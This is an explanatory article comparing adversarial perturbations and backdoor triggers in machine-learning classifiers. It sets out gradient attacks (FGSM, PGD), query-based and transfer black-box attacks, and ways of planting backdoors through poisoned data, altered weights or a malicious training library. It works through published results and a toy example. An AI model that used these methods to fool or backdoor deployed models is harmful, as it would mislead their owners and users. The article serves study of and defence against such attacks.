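# White-box and black-box attacks on machine-learning models, and how a backdoor trigger differs from an adversarial perturbation

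## What an adversarial perturbation and a backdoor trigger are

An adversarial perturbation and a backdoor trigger are both changes to an input that make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. To craft a perturbation, an attacker searches for a weakness in a trained model, whereas a trigger relies on a weakness that the attacker has already put into the model, usually by tampering with its training data.

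Most research on the two attacks concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes such as "stop sign" and "speed limit", but both attacks also work on text and audio models and on malware detectors. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates early perturbation attacks on spam filters to 2004 and the first backdoor attack by data poisoning to 2017.

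### Classifiers, training and two kinds of gradient

A classifier is a function that takes an input $x$, which for an image is a long list of pixel values, and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the output. How much each part of the input counts towards each score depends on the function's weights, a set of numbers $w$, so the function is often written $f_w(x)$. This description fits both a simple linear classifier, which may have a hundred weights, and a large neural network, which may have millions.

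Training sets the weights. The developer collects examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct label $y_i$, and chooses a loss $L$, a number that is large when the model's output is far from the label and small when it is close. The training program then looks for weights that make the average loss low:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f_w(x_i),\, y_i)$$

It does this with a gradient, a list of one slope per weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The program moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, then recomputes the slopes and repeats.

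The loss also has a slope with respect to every pixel, and perturbation attacks exploit this. Lecture notes from an MIT course, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Lecture 11*, set the two problems side by side. Training holds the examples fixed and lowers the loss by changing the weights. The attack holds the weights fixed and raises the loss by changing the input:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L(f_w(x+\delta),\, y)$$

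Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. Usually, $\Delta$ allows every pixel to change by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. The simplest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss.

For a linear classifier with two classes the two gradients are short enough to write out. Let the score be $s = w \cdot x + b$, where $b$ is a constant, let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and take the standard logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-ys})$. Then

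$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = -y\,\sigma(-ys)\,w_i \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = -y\,\sigma(-ys)\,x_i$$

where $\sigma(-ys)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that grows as the model gets the example more badly wrong. The slope for a pixel is proportional to its weight, and the slope for a weight is proportional to its pixel. So someone who wants to choose a damaging input needs to find out about the weights, while someone who wants to push a weight in a damaging direction can do it by choosing inputs, provided those inputs end up in the training set.

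### The two attacks

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a correctly classified image, picked a wrong label, and used optimisation to search for the smallest change that would make the network give that label while keeping every pixel within its valid range. The change is the adversarial perturbation, and the changed image is the adversarial example. They found an adversarial example for every image they tried, in every network they studied. For AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, the typical change per pixel averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, too little for a person to notice.

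Random noise is far less effective than an adversarial perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits until they were hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth as large, computed for that classifier, reduced its accuracy to zero.

An adversarial perturbation changes the model's answer while the correct answer stays the same. Keeping it small is more a convenience than part of the definition. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark for models that resist these attacks, counts a perturbation as successful if it belongs to the permitted set $\Delta$ and the model's output differs from the true label. Researchers typically choose $\Delta$ so that nothing in it would alter what the picture shows. A few stickers on a road sign can meet that condition even though anyone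 can see them.

A backdoor is a hidden rule inside the model. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, a 2026 paper, describes a model that behaves normally until the trigger appears and then gives the output the attacker selected, called the target class. The most common way to plant the rule is data poisoning. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, sets out the steps. The attacker picks a trigger and adds it to a small share of the training examples. In the plain version, the attacker also changes the labels of those examples to the target class. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples keep their correct labels, and the model has to learn to associate the trigger with the target class without any mislabelled pictures that could reveal the attack. The developer then trains the model as usual. Once the model is in use, the attacker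 adds the trigger to an input and gets the target class.

Besides poisoning the training data, an attacker who runs the training can plant a backdoor by changing the training procedure, and one who gets hold of a finished model can do so by editing its weights. According to lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania, when someone accepts a "high performing model" from somebody else, its good performance is no evidence that it is free of a backdoor.

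Early triggers were visible patches in a fixed place in the image. Later ones included faint patterns blended over the whole image, changes to its frequency content, meaningful features of the scene, and triggers computed separately for each input. Some researchers say "trojan" instead of "backdoor", and many call perturbation attacks "evasion attacks".

These definitions overlap more than they seem to at first. The NIST glossary defines an adversarial example as a modified test input that makes a model misclassify or misbehave at deployment time. Read literally, that covers a stop sign with a backdoor trigger on it as well. To tell the attacks apart one has to look at the model as well as the input. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning*, do this with a single notation for both. Write $w_0$ for the weights that honest training would produce and $w_\varepsilon$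 for the weights after an attacker has interfered. An adversarial example $x_\varepsilon$ has to fool the honest model:

$$f_{w_0}(x) = y, \qquad f_{w_0}(x_\varepsilon) \neq y$$

A backdoor attack with target class $t$ has to produce weights that meet two conditions at once:

$$f_{w_\varepsilon}(x) = y, \qquad f_{w_\varepsilon}(x_\varepsilon) = t$$

The second pair does not include the honest weights. A backdoor attacker does not need to have seen an honest version of the model, and one may never have existed.

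### How researchers measure the attacks

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f_w(x_i) = y_i]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false, so the sum counts correct answers.

Robust accuracy sets a harder test. An input counts only if the model classifies it correctly under every perturbation in the permitted set:

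$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{\delta\in\Delta} \mathbf{1}[f_w(x_i+\delta) = y_i]$$

Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network. Researchers instead run a specified attack and count the inputs on which it fails. Since an attack can miss a perturbation that exists, the published figure is an upper bound, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Croce and colleagues therefore use AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in a fixed order, each only on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break. Other methods prove a lower bound, but it is often well below the true value.

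A robust accuracy figure means little without the attack used and the changes it was allowed to make. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The most robust model in the comparison has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% when AutoAttack may change each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of the full range. The best ordinary model in the comparison, which was not trained against such attacks, reaches 99.5% on clean images.

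Attack success rate looks at the matter from the attacker's side. It is the share of attacked inputs that receive the output the attacker wanted. For a target class $t$,

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x \in D_t} \mathbf{1}[f_w(x') = t]$$

where $x'$ is the input after the attack and $D_t$ contains only test inputs whose true class is something other than $t$. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) includes that restriction, and it is worth having. With ten classes of equal size and an accurate model, a trigger that did nothing at all would otherwise score about 10%, because the inputs that really belong to the target class would count as successes. If the attacker has no target class in mind, any wrong output counts.

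The term "robust accuracy" can confuse readers who move between the two literatures. It usually means accuracy in the worst case over a whole set of possible changes to an input. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, uses it for the share of triggered inputs that still receive their original class. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) calls this share "poisoned accuracy", which is the better name because the inputs already contain the attacker's trigger.

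### White-box, gray-box and black-box

In the NIST taxonomy, "white-box" and "black-box" describe how much an attacker knows about a model. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings the developer fixes before training). For perturbation attacks, they add the model's parameters, which include its weights. Full knowledge is a strong assumption, which researchers make mainly to test a system against the worst possible attacker, who also knows its defences.

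A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send the model inputs and see its outputs, as any customer of a cloud service can. Gray-box attacks cover everything between white-box and black-box. A gray-box attacker may know the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data, or may only have other data of the same kind as the training set.

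The taxonomy separates what an attacker knows from what an attacker can control. It lists the power to alter training data, test inputs, labels, source code or the model itself under the attacker's capabilities. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training data and test data, because the attacker has to plant the rule and later present the trigger. That requirement doesn't determine how much the attacker knows. For example, a person who posts doctored pictures online, hoping a company will collect them for training, may never learn what model the company trained.

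Some papers use "white-box" and "black-box" differently. Abad and colleagues apply the terms to defenders as well as attackers, and use them to describe control as well as access. Their white-box party has full access to the weights, the training process and the data. Their black-box attacker can influence the model only indirectly, for instance by putting stickers on stop signs that somebody may later photograph for a training set. *Backdoor Attacks and Defences in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls a defender white-box if they have the model's internals or its training data, and black-box if they can only query the model. Readers need to know whose access the label describes, because an attacker with white-box access may face a defender with black-box access, as when a company trains a model and sells its answers but not its weights.

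### An illustration with a hundred pixels

The following example is made up, and simple enough to check by hand. A linear classifier looks at a picture of a road sign and computes a single score. A positive score means "stop" and a negative one means "not stop". The picture has 100 pixels with values between 0 and 1, all somewhere near the middle. Fifty of them have a weight of $+0.1$ and fifty a weight of $-0.1$. On one particular stop sign the pixels with positive weights average 0.55 and the others 0.45, so the score is

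$$50 \times 0.1 \times 0.55 \; - \; 50 \times 0.1 \times 0.45 = +0.5$$

and the classifier is right.

An attacker who knows the weights changes each pixel by 0.06, darkening the fifty with positive weights and brightening the rest. Each change lowers the score by only 0.006, but all hundred together lower it by 0.6, to $-0.1$, and the classifier no longer labels the image a stop sign. If the attacker had changed each pixel by 0.06 in a random direction, most of the changes would have cancelled out. The label would have changed only if at least 92 of the 100 changes happened to lower the score.

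*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that if a linear model has $n$ inputs and its weights have an average magnitude of $m$, changing every input by $\varepsilon$ can shift the score by $\varepsilon m n$. The more pixels an image has, the less each one has to change, as long as the weights do not shrink in proportion. In the paper's test, a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% after a change of 0.25 to each pixel. The most easily fooled linear digit classifier tested by Szegedy and colleagues got every training image wrong with an average distortion of just 0.062, so the 0.06 in the example is plausible.

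To illustrate the backdoor, we add one more pixel in the corner of the picture. This pixel is 0 in every clean image, and its weight is 0 in the model without the backdoor. Setting the pixel to 1 doesn't change that model's output, because $0 \times 1 = 0$.

Suppose the attacker adds pictures of stop signs to the training set, with the corner pixel lit and the label "not stop". As the formula above showed, the slope of the loss for a weight is proportional to its pixel. The corner pixel is 0 in clean images, so only the poisoned pictures change the corner weight, and they push it down. Say training leaves it at $-2$ and the other weights as they were. Every clean image keeps the same score, since $-2 \times 0 = 0$. But when the attacker lights the corner pixel on the stop sign, the score falls from $+0.5$ to $-1.5$. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used this kind of trigger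 on a real digit classifier. It was a single bright pixel in a corner that they had checked was dark in the clean images.

| Input | Score, honest model | Score, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Every original pixel moved by 0.06 against its weight | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Corner pixel lit, nothing else changed | +0.5 | −1.5 |

In the perturbation attack, the attacker changed a hundred pixels and no weights. In the backdoor attack, the attacker changed the training data, which led the developer's training run to change one weight, and then lit one corner pixel. The perturbation fools both models because it uses a weakness that existed before anyone interfered, whereas the lit pixel fools only the model with the altered weight.

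The example also shows that the kind of attack and the attacker's knowledge of the model are separate matters. To work out the perturbation, the attacker needed the signs of a hundred weights. Reading them from the model would be a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, someone who could only submit pictures and see the scores could also find the signs by slightly changing one pixel at a time. The poisoner didn't need the weights, only a way to alter the training set and the knowledge that the corner is normally dark.

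Size doesn't clearly distinguish the two either, because which one is larger depends on how size is measured. The trigger changes its one pixel from 0 to 1, while the perturbation changes no pixel by more than 0.06. But the perturbation's changes add up to 6, compared with 1 for the trigger.

This toy model is much simpler than a deep network. Because it is linear, the same hundred nudges lower the score of every picture by 0.6. In a deep network the slopes differ from one image to the next, so a perturbation computed for one picture may do nothing to another. In the example, poisoned training changes only the corner weight, but in practice the poisoned pictures would affect the other hundred weights too. A real network needs enough spare capacity to learn the extra rule without disrupting what else it has learned. Anyone reading the toy model's weights would also notice a $-2$ among values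 of 0.1, whereas a backdoor in a network with millions of weights can be spread over many of them, so that no single weight looks out of place.

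## The case for separating the attacks by access to the model

In the road-sign example, the perturbation attacker had to find out whether each of a hundred weights was positive or negative, while the poisoner needed none of this information. This suggests that the two attacks can be told apart by access to the model. A perturbation would be a white-box attack, which the attacker computes from the model's gradients, and a backdoor would be a black-box attack by someone who may never have seen the model.

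Sources support each half of the rule that adversarial perturbations are white-box attacks and backdoors are black-box attacks. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a review of attacks and defences, states that most adversarial example attacks are white-box and that many of them calculate gradients. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) planted backdoors in face recognition models, assuming that the attacker did not know the architecture, weights or training data. Zhao, Ur and Cash (2018) come close to stating the whole rule in *Adversarial Deep Learning*, a university lecture. They list "White box perturbation attacks" beside backdoor attacks in their outline, and later compare white-box access to getting the combination of a vault from the bank. But they do not call backdoors black-box, and they also cover black-box perturbations.

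An adversarial perturbation has to fit a model that has already been trained, so the attacker must learn something about that model. A poisoner chooses the trigger before training, and the developer's training run then adjusts the weights to fit it, calculating all the gradients the attack needs.

Chen and colleagues' experiment shows that a poisoner may need to know little about the model or its training data. They used about 600,000 photographs of 1,283 people and made the poison from images kept separate from the training set, which the simulated attacker never saw. Adding 57 pictures of faces with purple sunglasses, all labelled as the target person, gave an attack success rate above 90% and left the model's accuracy on clean photographs about the same. The training set held fewer than 500 photographs per person on average, so 57 was more than a tenth of the average. The success rate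 also depended on the trigger, and was only 7.25% when they faintly blended a large pair of black-framed glasses into the same number of training pictures. An attacker who can't see the model has to guess which trigger it will learn easily, or test triggers on a model of their own.

### The fast gradient sign method

An attacker who has the weights wants the change $\delta$ that raises the loss as much as possible without moving any pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. For a deep network no formula gives the exact answer. Close to the original image, however, the loss behaves almost like a linear function of the pixels, and for a linear function the answer is easy. Write $g = \nabla_x L(f_w(x), y)$ for the list of slopes, one per pixel. Then

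$$L(f_w(x+\delta),\, y) \;\approx\; L(f_w(x),\, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\delta$. In the sum each pixel has its own term, and the limit on one pixel does not affect the others, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. The largest value that $g_i\delta_i$ can take is $\varepsilon|g_i|$. The attacker reaches it by raising the pixel by $\varepsilon$ if its slope is positive and lowering it by $\varepsilon$ if its slope is negative. Doing this for every pixel gives the fast gradient sign method:

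$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

If the approximation holds, the loss rises by $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. Only the sign of each slope affects the perturbation. A pixel with a slope close to zero moves as far as one with a steep slope, because the limit allows it and even a small slope adds to the loss.

The method takes little compute because backpropagation, which training programs use to find the slopes for the weights, also finds the slopes for all the pixels in a single backward pass through the network. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the result is exact for logistic regression, because the loss depends on the pixels only through a linear score. For the road-sign classifier, the formula gives the same hundred changes of 0.06 as before.

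In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on several networks. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they changed each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. People can still read the digits easily after this change, because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. A maxout network, a type of neural network, misclassified 89.4% of the resulting adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A simpler classifier without hidden layers misclassified 99.9%. On CIFAR-10, a change of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15%. These figures are now of historical interest, since none of the networks had any protection against the attack.

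### Projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method relies on the slopes at the original image for the whole distance. In a deep network the slopes change along the way, and a direction that raises the loss at first may lower it later. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many short steps and recomputing the slopes after each one. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the attacker proceeds as follows:

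1. Add a random change to the original image, within the limit $\varepsilon$ for each pixel.
2. Compute the slopes of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, move it back to the nearest value that the limit permits. Do the same for pixels outside the valid range of brightness.
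5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with $x^{k}$ for the image after $k$ steps and $\Pi$ for the correction in step 4,

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_w(x^{k}),\, y))\big)$$

The correction is the "projection" in the name. "Descent" is a leftover from training; here the attacker climbs.

Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist such attacks. They let each colour value change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 and took steps of 2. The network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. The one-step fast gradient sign method reduced this to 56.1%, seven steps of PGD to 50.0% and twenty steps to 45.8%. Testing the network with the one-step attack alone would have overestimated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of how researchers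 evaluate models with PGD, likewise recounts that the one-step method underestimated how vulnerable models are in the worst case.

The loss of a deep network has many separate peaks, so PGD might get stuck at a poor one. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images. The peaks it found were far apart but nearly equal in height. They conjectured that no attacker who uses only gradients will find much higher ones. Their experiments support this but don't prove it, and they acknowledge that isolated higher peaks could exist.

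So far the attacker has accepted any wrong answer, which makes the attack untargeted. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class $t$ and lowers the loss that the model would have if $t$ were the right label. Two things in the formula change, the label and the sign:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_w(x^{k}),\, t))\big)$$

With two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same, because leaving one class means entering the other. With a thousand classes, they differ a good deal. An untargeted attack on a picture of a dog may succeed by making the model predict another breed, while a targeted attack may have to make it predict a lorry. Most backdoors send inputs to a chosen class, so it is fairer to compare them with targeted attacks.

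### Perturbations made without the weights

Both methods use the weights for one purpose, to obtain slopes. An attacker who can submit images and read the scores can estimate the slopes instead. Raise one pixel by a small amount $h$, query the model, lower the pixel by $h$ from its original value, query again, and compare:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \;\approx\; \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

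Here $e_i$ is an image that is 1 at pixel $i$ and 0 everywhere else. The attacker can compute the loss from the scores, so the formula requires nothing from inside the model.

This takes two queries per value. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ values, so one complete estimate takes 6,144 queries, and seven steps of PGD would take 43,008. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for larger classifiers, one estimate takes 301,056 queries.

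*ZOO* (2017), short for "zeroth order optimization", turned the idea into a practical attack. It adapts a strong white-box attack by replacing the loss with one that depends only on the model's outputs and the desired class. It picks an input value at random, estimates the slope for that value with two queries, changes the value and picks another, instead of estimating every slope before making a change. The attack still succeeds when the estimates are rough, as is to be expected of gradient attacks in general. The fast gradient sign method, for instance, would give the same perturbation from any estimates with the right signs.

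According to *GenAttack* (2018), the total number of queries was still a serious weakness of *ZOO*. One remedy is to change all the pixels at once in a random direction. Two queries then give the slope along that direction, and averaging over many directions gives a noisy estimate of the full gradient. Fifty directions take 100 queries per step instead of 6,144. An attacker who has estimated gradients can feed them into any white-box method, according to lecture slides from Duke University.

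Other attacks use no gradients. In one scheme in the Duke slides, the attacker takes a direction from a fixed list, tries a small step forwards or backwards along it, and keeps the step if the score of the correct class falls. The square attack, which lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania describe as a localised random search, tries random changes to square patches of the image. It is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, the usual test of robust accuracy, so that test already includes a black-box attack.

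Some services return only a label, which a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't alter, so the difference formula yields zero. Vakanski (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, lists a decision-based attack by Brendel and colleagues (2018) among the answers to this problem. The attacker starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong. The image ends up close to the original but just across the boundary. The attacker learns from each query only which side of the boundary an image is on, so such attacks are less efficient than those that use scores. Ten queries can locate the boundary on a straight line between two images to within a thousandth of the line's length, but the attacker then has to search for better lines in a space with thousands of dimensions.

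A transfer attack may need no queries to the target before the attack itself. The attacker trains a substitute model, computes perturbations from its weights, and uses them on the target. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), a survey, distinguishes two ways to get the substitute. An attacker who has data like the target's training data can train on that, while one who doesn't can send inputs to the target and use its outputs as labels. The second way can take a lot of resources, and *GenAttack* describes it as hardly feasible against large image models.

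Transfer works because separately trained models often make the same mistakes, but it is less reliable than having the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues measured transfer between two maxout networks, one ordinary and one trained on adversarial examples. Examples from the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time, compared with 89.4% for examples made with the ordinary network's own gradients. In the other direction, however, examples from the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, slightly more than the 17.9% for examples computed from its own weights. A white-box attacker could also have used the transferred examples, so the lower figure reflects a weak one-step attack rather than a disadvantage in knowing the weights.

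The choice of substitute made a large difference on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Seven steps of PGD with the network's own weights reduced its accuracy from 87.3% on clean images to 50.0%. The same attack reduced accuracy only to 64.2% when the perturbations came from a separately trained copy, and to 86.0% when they came from a copy with ordinary training.

*Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) reports a later test on an ordinary, clean classifier, using targeted PGD perturbations from four substitute models. The perturbations sent images to the chosen class 75.5% of the time when the substitute had the same architecture as the target, 61.4% when it had a closely related one, and 43.8% and 40.9% for two networks of different design. The attacker never had access to the target's weights.

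Zhao and colleagues said in 2018 that black-box perturbations work "sort of", because they take thousands of queries and are easy to notice in practice. This is a fair objection to query-based attacks on a service that monitors its customers, but it does not apply to transfer attacks, where the attacker searches for the perturbation on their own model.

### Backdoors planted by someone who knows the model

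The other half of the rule also has many exceptions. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) sorts backdoor attacks into white-box, gray-box and black-box, and places the best-known one, BadNets, among the white-box attacks. *Gradient Shaping* (2023), however, describes its threat model as black-box and "similar to that used in the BadNet project".

The two labels are compatible if one describes the attacker's access and the other describes what the attack uses. In the outsourcing scenario that Gu and colleagues studied, a contractor trains the model for a client and so has the data, the architecture and the weights. But stamping a bright patch on some images and relabelling them uses none of this access. An outsider who could only slip images into the dataset could do the same.

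Other backdoor attacks do use the weights. Li and colleagues describe a "trojaning" attack by Liu and colleagues (2017), in which the attacker has a finished model but not its training data. The attacker chooses some of the network's internal units and computes a trigger that activates them as strongly as possible. Like the search for a perturbation, this step searches over pixels with the weights held fixed. The attacker then retrains the model to link those units to the target class. Because the trigger already activates the units strongly, the retraining takes less data.

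Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*, measured how much such knowledge helps an attacker by running one attack under several assumptions. They attacked a classifier that sorts German road signs into 43 classes. The attacker computed a faint pattern that pushed signs of one class towards another, using gradients from the classifier if it was available and from a substitute model otherwise. While the developer was updating the classifier, the attacker added ten images with the pattern and the wrong label to each batch of 128.

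| What the attacker knew | Attack success rate | Loss of clean accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model and training data | 95.96% | 0.35 |
| Model only | 95.19% | 0.87 |
| Training data only | 91.52% | 0.72 |
| Neither | 93.12% | 1.16 |

Full knowledge raised the success rate by less than three points over no knowledge. Each figure is an average over only five pairs of classes, so differences of this size may be partly chance. Knowledge made more difference with a simpler trigger, a regular grid of slightly brightened pixels. In a second experiment, Liao and colleagues added 10,000 poisoned images before training began. The grid's success rate was 50.85% when the attacker made these from a separate, smaller collection of images, and 88.22% when the attacker used the training images themselves. They attribute the gap to the greater variety of the training images, because the model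 tended to memorise less varied poisoned images instead of learning the grid.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without touching the training data, and the knowledge this requires varies. Earlier attacks on the weights of models already in use relied on gradients, so the attacker had to analyse each victim model separately. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) presents an attack that requires knowledge of only the architecture. The attacker prepares a set of replacement weights in advance, and the same set works on every model with that architecture, whatever its task. An attack by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov requires even less knowledge, and Li and colleagues classify it as black-box. The attacker hides extra instructions in a public code library for training models. When a company trains with the library, the code generates poisoned examples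 and trains the backdoor into the model, although the attacker has seen neither the company's data nor its model.

Recent work often varies the attacker's knowledge within a single attack. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) describes a backdoor attack for white-box, gray-box and black-box attackers. In all three settings, the attacker can only add poisoned samples to the data and has no control over training. The settings differ in how closely the attacker's own model and data resemble the victim's. In the black-box setting, the attacker does not know the victim's task and works with public models and synthetic data.

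### Attack type against knowledge

The table below gives a documented example for each combination. The columns follow the NIST definitions from the previous section, which cover knowledge of the training data as well as the model. Backdoors take up two rows because an attacker can plant them either through the data or through the model and its training code.

| | White-box attacker | Gray-box attacker | Black-box attacker |
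|---|---|---|---|
| **Adversarial perturbation** | Mądry and colleagues: PGD with the target's own weights | Zhao and colleagues: perturbations computed on the public model from which the target was adapted | *ZOO*: slopes estimated from the target's scores |
| **Backdoor planted through the data** | Liao and colleagues: faint trigger computed from the victim model and its training data | *Diversity Matters*: attacker has the training set but knows nothing of the model | Chen and colleagues: sunglasses as a trigger, with model and data unknown |
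| **Backdoor planted through the model or its training** | Gu and colleagues: contractor trains the model for a client | *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*: replacement weights prepared from the architecture alone | Li and colleagues: malicious code in a public training library |

Many companies build a classifier by taking a large public model, keeping most of its layers and retraining only the last ones on their own data. Zhao and colleagues describe a gray-box attack on such classifiers by Wang and colleagues (2018), in which the attacker has the public model but not the company's version. The attacker alters a picture of one person until its values at an inner layer of the public model match those of a picture of someone else. If the company left the layers up to that point unchanged, the later layers receive the same values for both pictures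 and must give the same answer, however much they were retrained. The attack succeeded for 92.6% of image pairs in face recognition. When the defenders retrained the company's model to move its inner values away from the public model's, the success rate fell to 30.87% and the model's accuracy fell by 2.86 points.

The other is *Diversity Matters* (2026), which presents a method for choosing the best images to poison. The attacker chooses them with a public image model and knows nothing about the victim's architecture, weights or training procedure. The paper calls this black-box, but the attack is gray-box on the NIST scale because the attacker has the entire clean training set, which Chen and colleagues' attacker lacked.

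*Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) describes BADAAS as a black-box backdoor attack, although the attacker changes no training data or weights and adds no trigger to the input. Under the definitions used here, BADAAS is not a backdoor attack, because nobody has planted anything in the model. Like an adversarial perturbation, it exploits behaviour that the model already had.

### Three meanings of "white-box"

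The examples so far use "white-box" to describe what the attacker knows, but they differ on how much the attacker must know. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* requires total knowledge of the model and mentions access to its weights. *The Eminence in Shadow* defines its white-box attacker by access to the victim's architecture and data distribution and does not mention the weights.

"White-box" and "black-box" can also describe the defender's access, as in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*. The two meanings are easy to mix up. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) first defines white-box and black-box attacks by what the attacker can access. It then calls its own setting "black-box attacks" because the defender lacks the architecture and the training data, although the attacker who planted the backdoor may have had both.

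The third meaning comes from cryptography, where researchers define security by what an opponent with stated powers can't do. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) examines whether any efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. In the black-box version of the definition, the algorithm can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. In the white-box version, it receives a complete description of the model, including the weights. A backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm given that description can beat chance by more than a negligible amount.

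In that paper, the attacker trains the model and so knows everything about it in both versions. "White-box" describes the detector's power, not the attacker's. A phrase like "white-box backdoor" can therefore mean that the attacker knew the model, that the defender can inspect it, or that inspecting it would not reveal the backdoor. The first two can both be true of the same model, for instance when a contractor trains a classifier and gives the client the weights.

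### What access decides

Access to the model greatly affects how much work an attack takes. With the weights, one step of PGD takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Without them, the same step on a small colour image takes 6,144 queries if the gradient is estimated by the simplest method, and each query may cost money and leave a record. The HEART library's documentation, *White- vs. Black-Box Attacks*, therefore names the number of queries as the critical measure of a black-box perturbation attack.

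Access sometimes determines whether an attack is possible. An attacker who sees only labels cannot use *ZOO*, and one who has neither query access nor a suitable substitute model has nothing to compute a perturbation from. For backdoors, the more important limit is usually what the attacker can change. Someone who has read every weight of a model but cannot alter the model or its training cannot plant a backdoor in it, though they can still compute perturbations.

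None of this determines which kind of attack it is. If one attacker computes the slopes from the weights and another estimates them with 6,144 queries and gets every sign right, the fast gradient sign method gives both the same image. It would be odd to count these as different kinds of attack just because one attacker did more work.

*Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* covers the converse case, in which the attacker's access stays the same and the kind of attack changes. The success rates above, for perturbations from four substitutes against a clean classifier, average 55%. The experimenters also trained a classifier after poisoning 1% of its training data with perturbations of this type, so that the perturbations could serve as triggers. Against the poisoned classifier, the average was 90%. The attacker made the perturbations on a substitute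 in both cases, without the target's weights, so the increase came from the poisoning.

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, divides adversarial examples into white-box attacks, which use the model's architecture and weights, and black-box attacks, which use repeated queries. It uses other criteria to distinguish adversarial examples from backdoors, mainly the stage of a model's development and use at which the attacker interferes.

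## The case for separating them by when the attacker acts

Most surveys separate the two attacks by stage. An attacker who uses an adversarial perturbation changes the inputs to a model already in use, whereas an attacker who plants a backdoor interferes before the model is finished. Vassilev and colleagues build the NIST taxonomy on this division, placing poisoning attacks in the training stage. In the deployment stage, the attacker can only alter inputs or try to extract private information.

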